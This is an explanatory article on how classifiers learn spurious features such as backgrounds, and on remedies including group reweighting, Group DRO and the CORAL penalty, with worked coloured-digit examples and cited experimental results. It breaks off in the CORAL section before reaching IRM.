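# Invariant risk minimisation and CORAL penalties added to reweighted losses

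## The problem of misleading correlations in training data

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and correlation alignment (CORAL) are penalties added to a machine-learning model's training loss. They address the risk that a classifier, a model that assigns labels to inputs, will learn a feature that predicts the label well in its training data but fails elsewhere. Reweighting, an older remedy, makes some parts of the training data count for more in the loss than their size alone would warrant, and it can be combined with such a penalty in a single loss.

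The standard illustration is a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed how a commercial image-recognition service labelled three photographs of cows. It returned "cow" with 99% confidence for one on an alpine pasture. For one seaside photograph, its top five labels included no animal, and for another, its most specific animal label was "mammal". Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this into a thought experiment about telling cows from camels. Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a network can do very well in training by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it fails on an easy picture of a cow standing on sand.

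Three photographs are weak evidence, but Beery and colleagues also measured error rates on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. Each trap records much the same background every time, and no photographer chooses the scene. A classifier trained on pictures from ten traps mislabelled 19% of animal pictures at those traps and 41% at nine other traps in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at the other traps was still more than double. The background is therefore probably only part of the problem, since lighting, viewpoint and camera type also differ from trap to trap.

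The problem persists in larger models. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on tissue images for many later uses. Their features predicted a slide's hospital more accurately than its tissue source or cancer type, and misclassified slides tended to be confused with slides of other classes from the same hospital. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) measured and corrected for differences between hospitals, which arise from staining, scanners, surgical technique and laboratory protocol.

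*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 124 associations from real datasets that mislead models answering questions about images. For example, an umbrella can lead a model to answer "rainy" when the sun is shining. None of the 15 then-current models tested beat random guessing on the original images, although they correctly answered 64% to 85% of ordinary questions from the same sources. This contrast somewhat overstates the effect, because the team built the collection from questions that one of the models, GPT-4o, had already got wrong. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats reliance on backgrounds as an open problem.

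### Why ordinary training learns the background

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools all the training examples and looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the inputs, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are their labels, and $\ell$ is a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. This average does not distinguish the shape of the cow from the grass beneath it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that ERM assumes training and test examples come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, using the grass is not a mistake, because it carries information about the label and a model that ignored it could do worse.

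This explains the cases where the reliable feature is noisy and the background adds information. It does not explain the cow example, because an animal's shape is enough to identify it. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this case using linear classifiers on tasks where one feature predicts the label perfectly. They found two reasons why training still puts weight on the background.

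One reason is geometric. Given enough time, gradient descent on separable data approaches the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that still puts every example on the correct side by a fixed margin. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights needed to separate real images by shape alone grow with the number of images. There is a cheaper solution. The classifier can use the background to handle the majority (cows on grass, camels on sand) and keep the shape weights only large enough for the few exceptions. If $\|w_{\min}\|$ is the size of the weights that fit the exceptions by shape and $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ the size needed for everything, then the weight on a background feature with values ±1 is at least

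$$1 - 2\sqrt{\|w_{\min}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|}$$

As the exceptions become rarer, the ratio shrinks and this bound approaches 1. Reversing the background at test time then reduces a margin of about 1 by about 2, which flips the prediction.

The other reason is statistical and applies even when the geometry is harmless. Early in training all examples have about the same loss, so each has about the same influence on the weights. If the background (with values $\pm B$) matches the label in a fraction $p$ of examples, the first steps change the background weight in proportion to $pB - (1-p)B = (2p-1)B$, which is $0.8B$ at $p = 0.9$ and zero at $p = 0.5$. Later steps correct the error, but only at a rate of about $1/\ln t$ in training time $t$, so training normally stops before they finish.

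To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset with equal numbers of matching and conflicting examples, then duplicated the matching ones until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The networks became more vulnerable to a change in the spurious feature, even though duplicates leave the geometry unchanged. Duplicating an example has the same effect on the average loss as multiplying its weight, so there is good reason to expect that reweighting can help. However, the theorems cover only linear models on deliberately easy tasks, and Nagarajan and colleagues warn that deep networks on real data can fail in other ways too.

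### Environments, groups and two kinds of test

An *environment* is a source of data with its own distribution $P^e(X,Y)$ over inputs and labels, such as one hospital or one camera. Many papers say "domain" instead. The *risk* of a model in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^e}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

It often helps to split the model $f$ into a *representation* $\Phi$, which turns an input into a vector of features, and a final classifier $w$, which turns that vector into a prediction, so that $f = w \circ \Phi$. A feature is *invariant* if, given its value, the probability of each label is the same in every environment considered. A *spurious feature* has a link to the label that holds in the training data but changes or reverses elsewhere.

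*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correlations that arise because the label generates the feature, because the two share a hidden common cause, or because of selection, when some combinations of feature and label are more likely than others to enter the dataset. The cow pictures are an example of selection. Cows can stand on sand, but few photographs of them doing so end up in the dataset.

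A *group* is a subset of the data defined by an attribute, usually combined with the label. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the widely used Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose little more than one percentage point of training accuracy. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, an ERM model reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on its worst group.

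Papers do not use the terms "environment", "group" and "domain" consistently. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) notes that its environments are not the same as Sagawa and colleagues' groups, while *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, uses "domain" for both hospitals and demographic categories. In practice, the choice of term matters less than which of two situations the model will meet after training.

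In *domain generalisation*, models are tested on environments that don't appear in the training data. In the WILDS tumour-detection task, models train on tissue slides from some hospitals and are usually judged by their average accuracy on slides from another. ERM models scored 93.2% on held-out slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from the new one.

In *subpopulation shift*, training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. Training data are a mixture $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$ of group distributions, and test data are a mixture $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$ with unknown proportions $\beta_g$. The risk on a test mixture is the average of the group risks weighted by $\beta_g$, so it is highest when the mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest risk. Preparing for every $\beta$ therefore means minimising the risk of the worst group. CelebA, a dataset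 of celebrity faces, is a typical case. It has very few blond men, so models that predict hair colour learn to use gender (*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, 2025).

Under subpopulation shift, reweighting can increase the influence of neglected examples because they are already in the training set. It cannot do this for slides from a hospital that contributed none. Some problems mix the two situations, such as the WILDS satellite-image task, where the test years are new but the world regions are not.

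Some subpopulation shifts don't involve a spurious feature. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2023) also includes rare attributes, rare classes, and attributes missing from training altogether. Waterbirds has rare attributes and rare classes as well as misleading backgrounds, so a method can improve worst-group accuracy on it without breaking the link between bird and background.

### The coloured-digits example

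Real datasets rarely reveal how strong a spurious link is, so Arjovsky and colleagues built one in which every probability is known. Colored MNIST, the coloured-digits example, starts from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in grey. Each image goes through three steps:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get a preliminary label of 0, and digits 5 to 9 a preliminary label of 1, which makes the two labels about equally common.
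2. With probability 0.25 the label flips. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
3. The image becomes red for label 1 and green for label 0, except that with a probability set separately for each environment it gets the other colour. That probability is 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
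|---|---|---|---|
| Digit agrees with label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with label | 80% | 90% | 10% |

The digit is the invariant feature and colour is the spurious one. When the two training environments are pooled in equal parts, a rule that uses only colour is right for 85% of training images and 10% of test images, while a rule that uses only the digit is right for 75% of both.

A model that uses both features can still be misled by the colour. Yang, Zhang and colleagues write the probability of a label as the evidence from the reliable features multiplied by a correction for the attribute. For a red 3, the digit alone gives label 1 a probability of 0.25. Among the pooled training images, 85% of those with label 1 are red, compared with 32.5% of all those showing a low digit, so the correction is 0.85/0.325, or about 2.6, which raises the probability to 0.65. The best possible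 predictor for the training data therefore predicts label 1, as the colour indicates, and the digit only lowers its confidence. In the test environment, the true probability that a red 3 has label 1 is below 0.04.

The example is artificial in that the spurious feature is more informative than the invariant one throughout training. In the cow case, shape is more informative, so a model's reliance on the spurious feature must come from the skews that Nagarajan and colleagues describe.

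### One loss with weights and a penalty

The combined objective fits on one line:

$$\min_f \; \sum_k q_k\, R_k(f) \;+\; \lambda\, \Omega(f)$$

The index $k$ runs over environments or groups, $R_k$ is the risk on each, $q_k$ is its weight, $\Omega$ is the penalty, and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the penalty weight. Setting $\lambda = 0$ and each $q_k$ to the share of the data in $k$ gives ERM. The sum and the penalty can divide the data differently. For example, a hospital could weight its loss by combinations of diagnosis and sex but compute the penalty across scanners.

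The weighted sum sets how much each group's errors count towards the loss. The weights can be fixed in advance or shifted during training towards the group with the highest loss, as in group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO). The penalty limits which features the model can rely on by penalising differences in its behaviour across environments. The CORAL penalty grows as feature statistics differ more between environments, and the IRM penalty grows as a single classifier gets further from being optimal in every environment.

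Neither the risk term nor the penalty is sufficient by itself. If a model ignores its input and always returns the same features, a penalty on differences in features is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss a version of this null solution and rely on the risk term to exclude it. Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ weakens that protection. It can also reduce accuracy on data that resemble the training set, because a spurious feature is useful there.

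The two terms also require different information. Weighting by group requires labels for the spurious attribute in the training data. Group DRO, for example, needs the group label of every training example, although not of test examples. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such labels as costly or infeasible to collect for large datasets. Someone must also suspect that an attribute matters before anyone can label it.

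An invariance penalty requires a record of which environment each example came from, which hospitals and camera networks often already have, but the spurious attribute need not be labelled or even named. As Grunenwald and colleagues stress for IRM, the environments must differ in how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the label. Splitting one dataset at random is useless for this purpose because the resulting environments all follow the same distribution. Careless data preparation can also remove the differences. MNIST's handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, but its curators shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes.

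*ZIN* (2022) argues that input-label pairs alone cannot, even in theory, separate spurious features from invariant ones. Methods that infer environments, such as *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), must therefore assume something about how spurious features appear to a model. ProME also infers its environments, but it still uses group labels on a smaller validation set to choose the final model.

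In the coloured digits example, whether comparing environments helps depends on how the environments differ. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training environments, instead of 80% in one and 90% in the other, the pooled data would have the same proportions and ERM would have the same problem. But colour would then count as invariant across the training environments, so comparing them would give no reason to prefer the digit.

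## Setting the weights in the loss

The weighted sum in the combined objective, $\sum_k q_k R_k$, requires deciding how to divide the data and how much each part should count. The simplest choice gives each of the $K$ parts the same total weight, $q_k = 1/K$. Because $R_k$ averages over the $n_k$ examples in part $k$, each of those examples has a weight of $1/(K n_k)$. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) describe this as importance weighting in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. In general, an importance weight is an example's probability in the test data divided by its probability in the training data. Equal totals are therefore correct when every part is equally common in the test data.

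### Balancing environments, classes or groups

| Parts with equal weight | Weight of one example | Labels needed for training |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ environments | $1/(E\,n_e)$ | The source of each example |
| $C$ classes | $1/(C\,n_y)$ | None beyond the class labels |
| $G$ groups (label and attribute) | $1/(G\,n_{y,a})$ | The attribute of each example |

Environment weights stop the largest hospital from dominating the loss, but they do not change the link between the label and the spurious feature within any hospital.

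Class weights require no extra labelling, since every training example already has a class label. They correct an imbalance between classes but don't change the proportions within each class. In CelebA, 94% of the blond people are women, compared with 52% of the others, so gender still predicts hair colour after class weighting.

Group weights remove that information. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these options on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. Mean worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ERM, 76.2% with balanced classes and 78.4% with balanced groups. For all three, the team used attribute labels in a validation set to choose settings and stopping points. Without those labels, the results of the seven methods tested fell by 10 to 24 points, so even class weights worked best with some attribute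 labels.

The coloured-digits example shows what group weights do. Multiplying the weights in the table by the total number of examples makes the average weight 1, as in ERM. With the two training environments pooled in equal parts, the weights are:

| Group | Share of data | Weight per example | Share of loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1, red | 42.5% | 0.59 | 25% |
| Label 0, green | 42.5% | 0.59 | 25% |
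| Label 1, green | 7.5% | 3.33 | 25% |
| Label 0, red | 7.5% | 3.33 | 25% |

The two labels now have equal total weight within each colour, so colour no longer predicts the label. Because colour depends only on the label, the digit is equally reliable in all four groups and still agrees with the label 75% of the time. For a red 3, the best prediction of the probability of label 1 drops from 0.65 to 0.25, the value based on the digit alone. Weighting by environment or class would change nothing here, because both environments and both labels are already equally common.

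This balance holds only for the pooled data. Under the same weights, colour agrees with the label 41% of the time in the first environment and 61% in the second. A penalty computed on the weighted data could therefore still depend on colour. Balancing the eight combinations of label, colour and environment would remove this difference between environments.

The scale of the weights also matters once the loss includes a penalty. Some papers weight each example by $1/p_g$, where $p_g$ is its group's share of the data. This makes the loss $G$ times larger than the weights above do. A smaller learning rate compensates for this in ordinary training, but in the combined objective the same $\lambda$ gives the penalty only $1/G$ as much influence relative to the loss.

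### Weighting the loss or resampling the data

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to balance the classes in a dataset, which work the same way for groups. *Upweighting* multiplies the loss of examples from small classes or groups. *Upsampling* draws those examples more often and leaves the loss unchanged. *Subsetting* randomly discards examples once, before training, until every class or group is the same size as the smallest. The terms vary between papers. Idrissi and colleagues, for instance, call upsampling "reweighting".

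Upweighting and upsampling give the same gradient on average, but individual steps differ. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land would get a weight of about 21. A random batch of 128 images contains one or two of them on average, and more than a fifth of batches contain none, so upweighting produces occasional large steps. Upsampling puts about 32 such images in every batch, drawn repeatedly from the same 56.

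Subsetting avoids upsampling's repeated examples and makes training faster, but balancing the groups this way discards more than 95% of Waterbirds or CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues still recommend trying subsetting first, because it is less sensitive to regularisation settings and remains stable in long runs. Its mean worst-group accuracy with balanced groups was 78.8%, about the same as for upsampling.

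Subsetting by class is riskier. LaBonte and colleagues found that it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where landbirds are the larger class and include a small group photographed on water. Cutting the landbirds by a factor of 3.3 reduces that group from 184 images to about 56. In CelebA, the rare group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so subsetting keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%.

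### Group DRO

Equal weights can still produce unequal results, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, minimises the risk of the worst group:

$$\min_f \max_g R_g(f) \;=\; \min_f \max_{q} \sum_g q_g R_g(f)$$

On the right, the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because, as with test mixtures, the maximum puts all the weight on the worst group. In practice, moving all the weight to one group at each step makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues change it gradually:

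1. Start with equal weights $q_g = 1/G$.
2. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, then draw an example from it and compute its loss $\ell$.
3. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta \ell)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Update the model with the gradient of $\ell$ multiplied by the new $q_g$.
5. Return to step 2.

Practical versions use batches of examples and add less than 5% to training time. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the average of the successive models approaches the optimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps.

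Suppose a model of the coloured digits relies mostly on colour, with a loss of 0.2 in the two groups where colour agrees with the label and 2.0 in the other two. All four weights start at 0.25. With $\eta = 0.1$, one update lowers the weight of each low-loss group to 0.23 and raises the weight of each high-loss group to 0.27. If the losses stayed the same, the weights would reach 0.07 and 0.43 after ten updates. Errors on images whose colour conflicts with the label would then dominate the gradient and push the model away from using colour.

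For this example, the best solution is the same as with equal weights. A model that uses only the digit and predicts its label with probability 0.75 has an expected cross-entropy loss of 0.56 in every group. No model has a lower average loss over the balanced groups, and a model's worst-group loss is never below its average loss, so no model has a lower worst-group risk.

When groups differ in difficulty, the right fixed weights are harder to find. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, some set of weights makes the Group DRO solution optimal for the weighted loss. But finding those weights requires solving the Group DRO problem first. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, Group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to 1.0.

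### The original Group DRO experiments

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether the first sentence in a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, so a model can learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. The smallest of the six groups, entailment with negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

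The team trained each model in up to three ways. Standard training ran until the model fitted nearly all its training data. A second version used a much stronger L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters: its coefficient rose from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. A third stopped early, after one pass through the data for the image models and three for BERT. Worst-group test accuracies were:

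| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples even in the worst group. Group DRO had almost no advantage on CelebA and MultiNLI, because a model with near-zero loss on every example is near-optimal for both objectives. On Waterbirds it still gained 17 points, so a near-perfect fit does not always remove the effect of the weights.

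Regularisation on its own made ERM worse on the image datasets. A model that cannot fit all the training data has to make errors, and under ERM they fall where they add least to the average loss. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the ERM model classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples correctly, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. A stronger L2 penalty did not help BERT, and only early stopping improved its results.

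Sagawa and colleagues also compared Group DRO with fixed equal group weights, after tuning both. Group DRO was somewhat better on Waterbirds (91.4% against 88.0%) and CelebA (88.9% against 83.3%). On MultiNLI, Group DRO reached 77.7%, while fixed weights reached only 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%. The model with fixed weights appeared to fit the rare group extremely well and the other groups worse as a result. Idrissi and colleagues similarly found that simple balancing matched Group DRO within the margin of error on three datasets but trailed it by more than 8 points on MultiNLI.

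Some of the tuned results also include a correction for group size, because small groups tend to have a larger gap between training and test performance. On Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The correction adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, with a tuned constant $C$, which gives small groups more weight. With the strong L2 penalty, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

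The group labels need not be perfect. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM.

### Why weights lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights no longer had a clear effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, close to the 78% for models that differed only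 in their random starting point.

The shape of the usual loss explains much of this. Let $m$ be an example's margin, a measure of how far it lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. When $m$ is large, the cross-entropy loss is about $e^{-m}$, and a weight of $w$ changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

The weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln w$, which is only 5.5 even for a weight of 256. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent keeps increasing all the margins, so a fixed shift of 5.5 matters less and less, and the classifier approaches the max-margin solution with or without weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue more simply that a whole-number weight amounts to duplicating an example, and duplicates do not move the max-margin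 boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analyse this formally, including for non-linear networks.

The same reasoning explains why early stopping and a strong L2 penalty help. Early stopping ends training while the margins are still small enough for $\ln w$ to matter. A strong L2 penalty keeps the parameters, and therefore the margins, from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, does not limit their size. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty partly restored the effect of weights, but dropout did not. This is awkward, as they point out, because a weight's real influence then depends on the strength of an apparently unrelated penalty.

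Changing the weights during training does not avoid the problem. Zhai and colleagues studied linear models trained with squared loss that had more parameters than training examples. Each gradient step is a combination of the training inputs, and only one such combination fits all the labels exactly. So every weighting scheme that reaches zero training error, including Group DRO, ends at the same model as ERM. They also showed that the result holds approximately for very wide networks, and that regularisation helps only if it clearly worsens the fit to the training data. *Contextures* (2025) notes that deleting examples does change the solution, which is why subsetting can work when weighting doesn't.

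These results describe the end of very long training, and ordinary fine-tuning stops much earlier. BERT usually trains for three or four passes through the data, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiment the effects of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. Accuracy can suffer before then, however. LaBonte and colleagues balanced classes by upweighting or upsampling and found that worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training on CelebA and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. They attribute this to overfitting on the rare group within the smaller class. Well-chosen early stopping appeared to prevent most of the loss in accuracy.

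Model size also affects how well group weights work. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of increasing width on CelebA with group weights. The narrowest could not fit all the training data and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit all of it had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. When they balanced the groups by subsetting instead, a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

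Their explanation is that training favours the ways of fitting the data that memorise the fewest examples. In the pooled coloured digits, a network that predicts from colour must memorise the 15% of images where colour gives the wrong label, while one that predicts from the digit must memorise 25%. Weighting the loss leaves these counts unchanged. After subsetting to equal groups, colour is wrong for 50% of the remaining images and the digit is still wrong for 25%, so predicting from the digit requires less memorisation.

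Another option is to change the loss function. Wang and colleagues replaced its exponential tail with a polynomial one, so that a large margin $m$ gives a loss of about $1/m^\alpha$. A weight then rescales the margin by a constant factor, and this effect does not fade as margins grow. In their experiments on CelebA and an imbalanced image dataset, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 points of test accuracy.

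### Recent changes to group weighting

One way to reduce the training and labelling needed is to train the whole network with ERM and then retrain only its last layer on held-out data, where balance is easier to arrange. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why this sometimes helps even when the held-out data are imbalanced. They found that the benefit comes mainly from group balancing. Retraining gave large gains over ERM when the held-out data had better group balance than the training data, but no improvement when the balance was the same. Their experiments did not support their initial suspicion that the benefit came from a difference between the features of seen and unseen examples. Some methods that use no group labels balance the groups indirectly by emphasising examples that the first model gets wrong.

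The last layer has few parameters, so it often cannot fit all the held-out data, and weights keep their effect. However, the usual weights may be too small. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the weight on the rarer of two classes that makes their error rates equal:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

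Here $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of the rarer and the more common class, and $\delta$ is the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. If the rarer class makes up 20% of the data and there are five retraining examples per feature, the usual ratio is 4 but the formula gives 7. Once $\delta$ reaches $2\pi_+$, no finite weight makes the error rates equal. The derivation assumes squared loss and normally distributed features, but the best weight also increased with $\delta$ in tests on CelebA.

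*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that applying Group DRO to a finished model generally corrected more than last-layer retraining on balanced data. However, the starting losses were often so small that the updates were probably negligible, which favours applying the loss weights from the start of training.

Group DRO also assumes that each group has the same distribution in training and testing, which is doubtful for groups with few examples. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, allow for changes within groups as well as in their proportions. Before each update, their method moves an example's feature vector in the direction that increases the example's loss, by at most $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so examples from small groups can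 move further. It then updates the weights and the model as in Group DRO, using the loss at the new position.

To test this, Jo and colleagues trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses. On this version of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 59.8% for Group DRO and 72.1% for their method. On the original version, it was 89.3% and 90.4%, so their method had a large advantage only when the rare group changed between training and testing.

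When the test groups are entirely new, the worst training group may be a poor guide to the worst test group. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, studied product and film reviews in which each group is one reviewer and the test reviewers do not appear in training. They rank the groups by training accuracy and give the group at rank $r$, counting from 0 for the worst, a weight of

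$$\frac{\log_2(C+2)}{\log_2(r+2)}$$

up to a cutoff rank $C$, and a weight of 1 beyond it. With $C = 14$, the worst group has a weight of 4 and the third-worst a weight of 2. This spreads the emphasis over many poorly served reviewers, whereas the exponential update in Group DRO can concentrate it on a few.

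## Computing the CORAL penalty

CORAL began as a method for *unsupervised domain adaptation*, where a model has labelled examples from one environment, the source, but must work in another, the target, which supplies only unlabelled examples. Even without labels, the target examples show which features tend to occur together. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give the example of Western films, where most people wear hats, so a feature that detects heads may be correlated with one that detects hats. CORAL gives the source data the target's correlations before a classifier trains on that data.

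### From a transformation of the data to a loss

The first version of CORAL was a fixed linear transformation. Sun and colleagues scaled every feature to mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplied the source features by $C_S^{-1/2}$ to remove their correlations and by $C_T^{1/2}$ to add those of the target, where $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of the source and target features. They tested this on pictures of ten kinds of office object from four collections, training on one collection and testing on another. Average accuracy over the 12 possible pairings was 46.7%, compared with 37.8% without adaptation and 45.9% for the best of five other methods.

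A fixed transformation cannot change which features a network learns. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, therefore turned the difference between the two matrices into a loss that the network minimises during training:

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_S - C_T\|_F^2$$

The number $d$ is the number of features in the chosen layer, so each covariance matrix has $d$ rows and $d$ columns. The squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all $d^2$ entries. For $n$ examples with feature vectors $z_1$ to $z_n$ and mean $\mu$, the covariance matrix is

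$$C = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top$$

Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of features.

Despite its name, the loss compares covariances, not correlations, so it depends on the scale of the features. Halving every feature divides the loss by 16, and if another layer follows, it can undo the change by doubling its weights. A falling CORAL loss is therefore weak evidence that the environments have become more alike. Sun and Saenko applied the loss to the network's final outputs, where shrinking the values also makes the predictions less confident.

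Their experiments used three collections of pictures of 31 kinds of office object, taken from Amazon, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and set the penalty weight so that the classification loss and the CORAL loss were about equal at the end of training. Average accuracy over the six pairings was 72.1%, compared with 70.1% for the same network without the penalty and 70.4% for the linear version. The largest gain, from 61.6% to 66.4%, came from training on Amazon pictures and testing on webcam ones. In that pairing, the covariances were more than 100 times further apart, as measured by the CORAL loss, when the network was trained without the penalty. Between the SLR camera and the webcam, where accuracy was already above 95%, the gain was at most 0.3 points.

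The loss is still used in this form, for example in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026), which has the same factor of $1/4d^2$.

### Several training environments

If no examples from the test environment are available, the penalty can only compare the training environments with one another. The hope is that features with similar statistics in all of them will also have similar statistics in a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) and Koh and colleagues adapted CORAL in this way. With $E$ environments, the penalty averages over all pairs:

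$$\Omega_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{2}{E(E-1)}\sum_{e<e'}\Big(\|\mu_e-\mu_{e'}\|^2 + \|C_e-C_{e'}\|_F^2\Big)$$

Here $\mu_e$ and $C_e$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the features in environment $e$. The original linear method didn't need the means, because it first normalised every feature to have mean 0. A network's features may have different means in different environments. If one hospital's slides are all darker by the same amount, a brightness feature has a different mean there but the same variance, and a penalty on covariances alone would be zero.

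One training step has seven parts:

1. Pick a few training environments and draw the same number of examples from each.
2. Pass the examples through the network and collect their feature vectors, usually from the layer just before the final classifier.
3. Average the vectors of each environment to get $\mu_e$.
4. Subtract $\mu_e$ from each vector and compute $C_e$.
5. For each pair of environments, add up the squared differences between the means and between the covariances.
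6. Average over the pairs, multiply by $\lambda$ and add the result to the reweighted loss.
7. Compute the gradient of this total and update the network.

By default, Koh and colleagues draw eight examples per environment, so a batch of 32 covers four environments. Drawing equal numbers gives every environment the same weight in the classification loss, whatever its size. Their CORAL models therefore already combine a penalty with a reweighted loss.

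Step 7 shows what the penalty can respond to. For the two-environment Deep CORAL loss, the gradient with respect to the feature vector $z_i$ of a source example is

$$\frac{1}{d^2(n_S-1)}\,(C_S-C_T)(z_i-\mu_S)$$

where $n_S$ is the number of source examples in the batch. Suppose that a feature varies more in the source than in the target and is uncorrelated with the other features. A gradient step then moves its source values towards their mean and its target values away from theirs. The formula contains no labels, so the penalty pushes on a useful feature and a misleading one in the same way.

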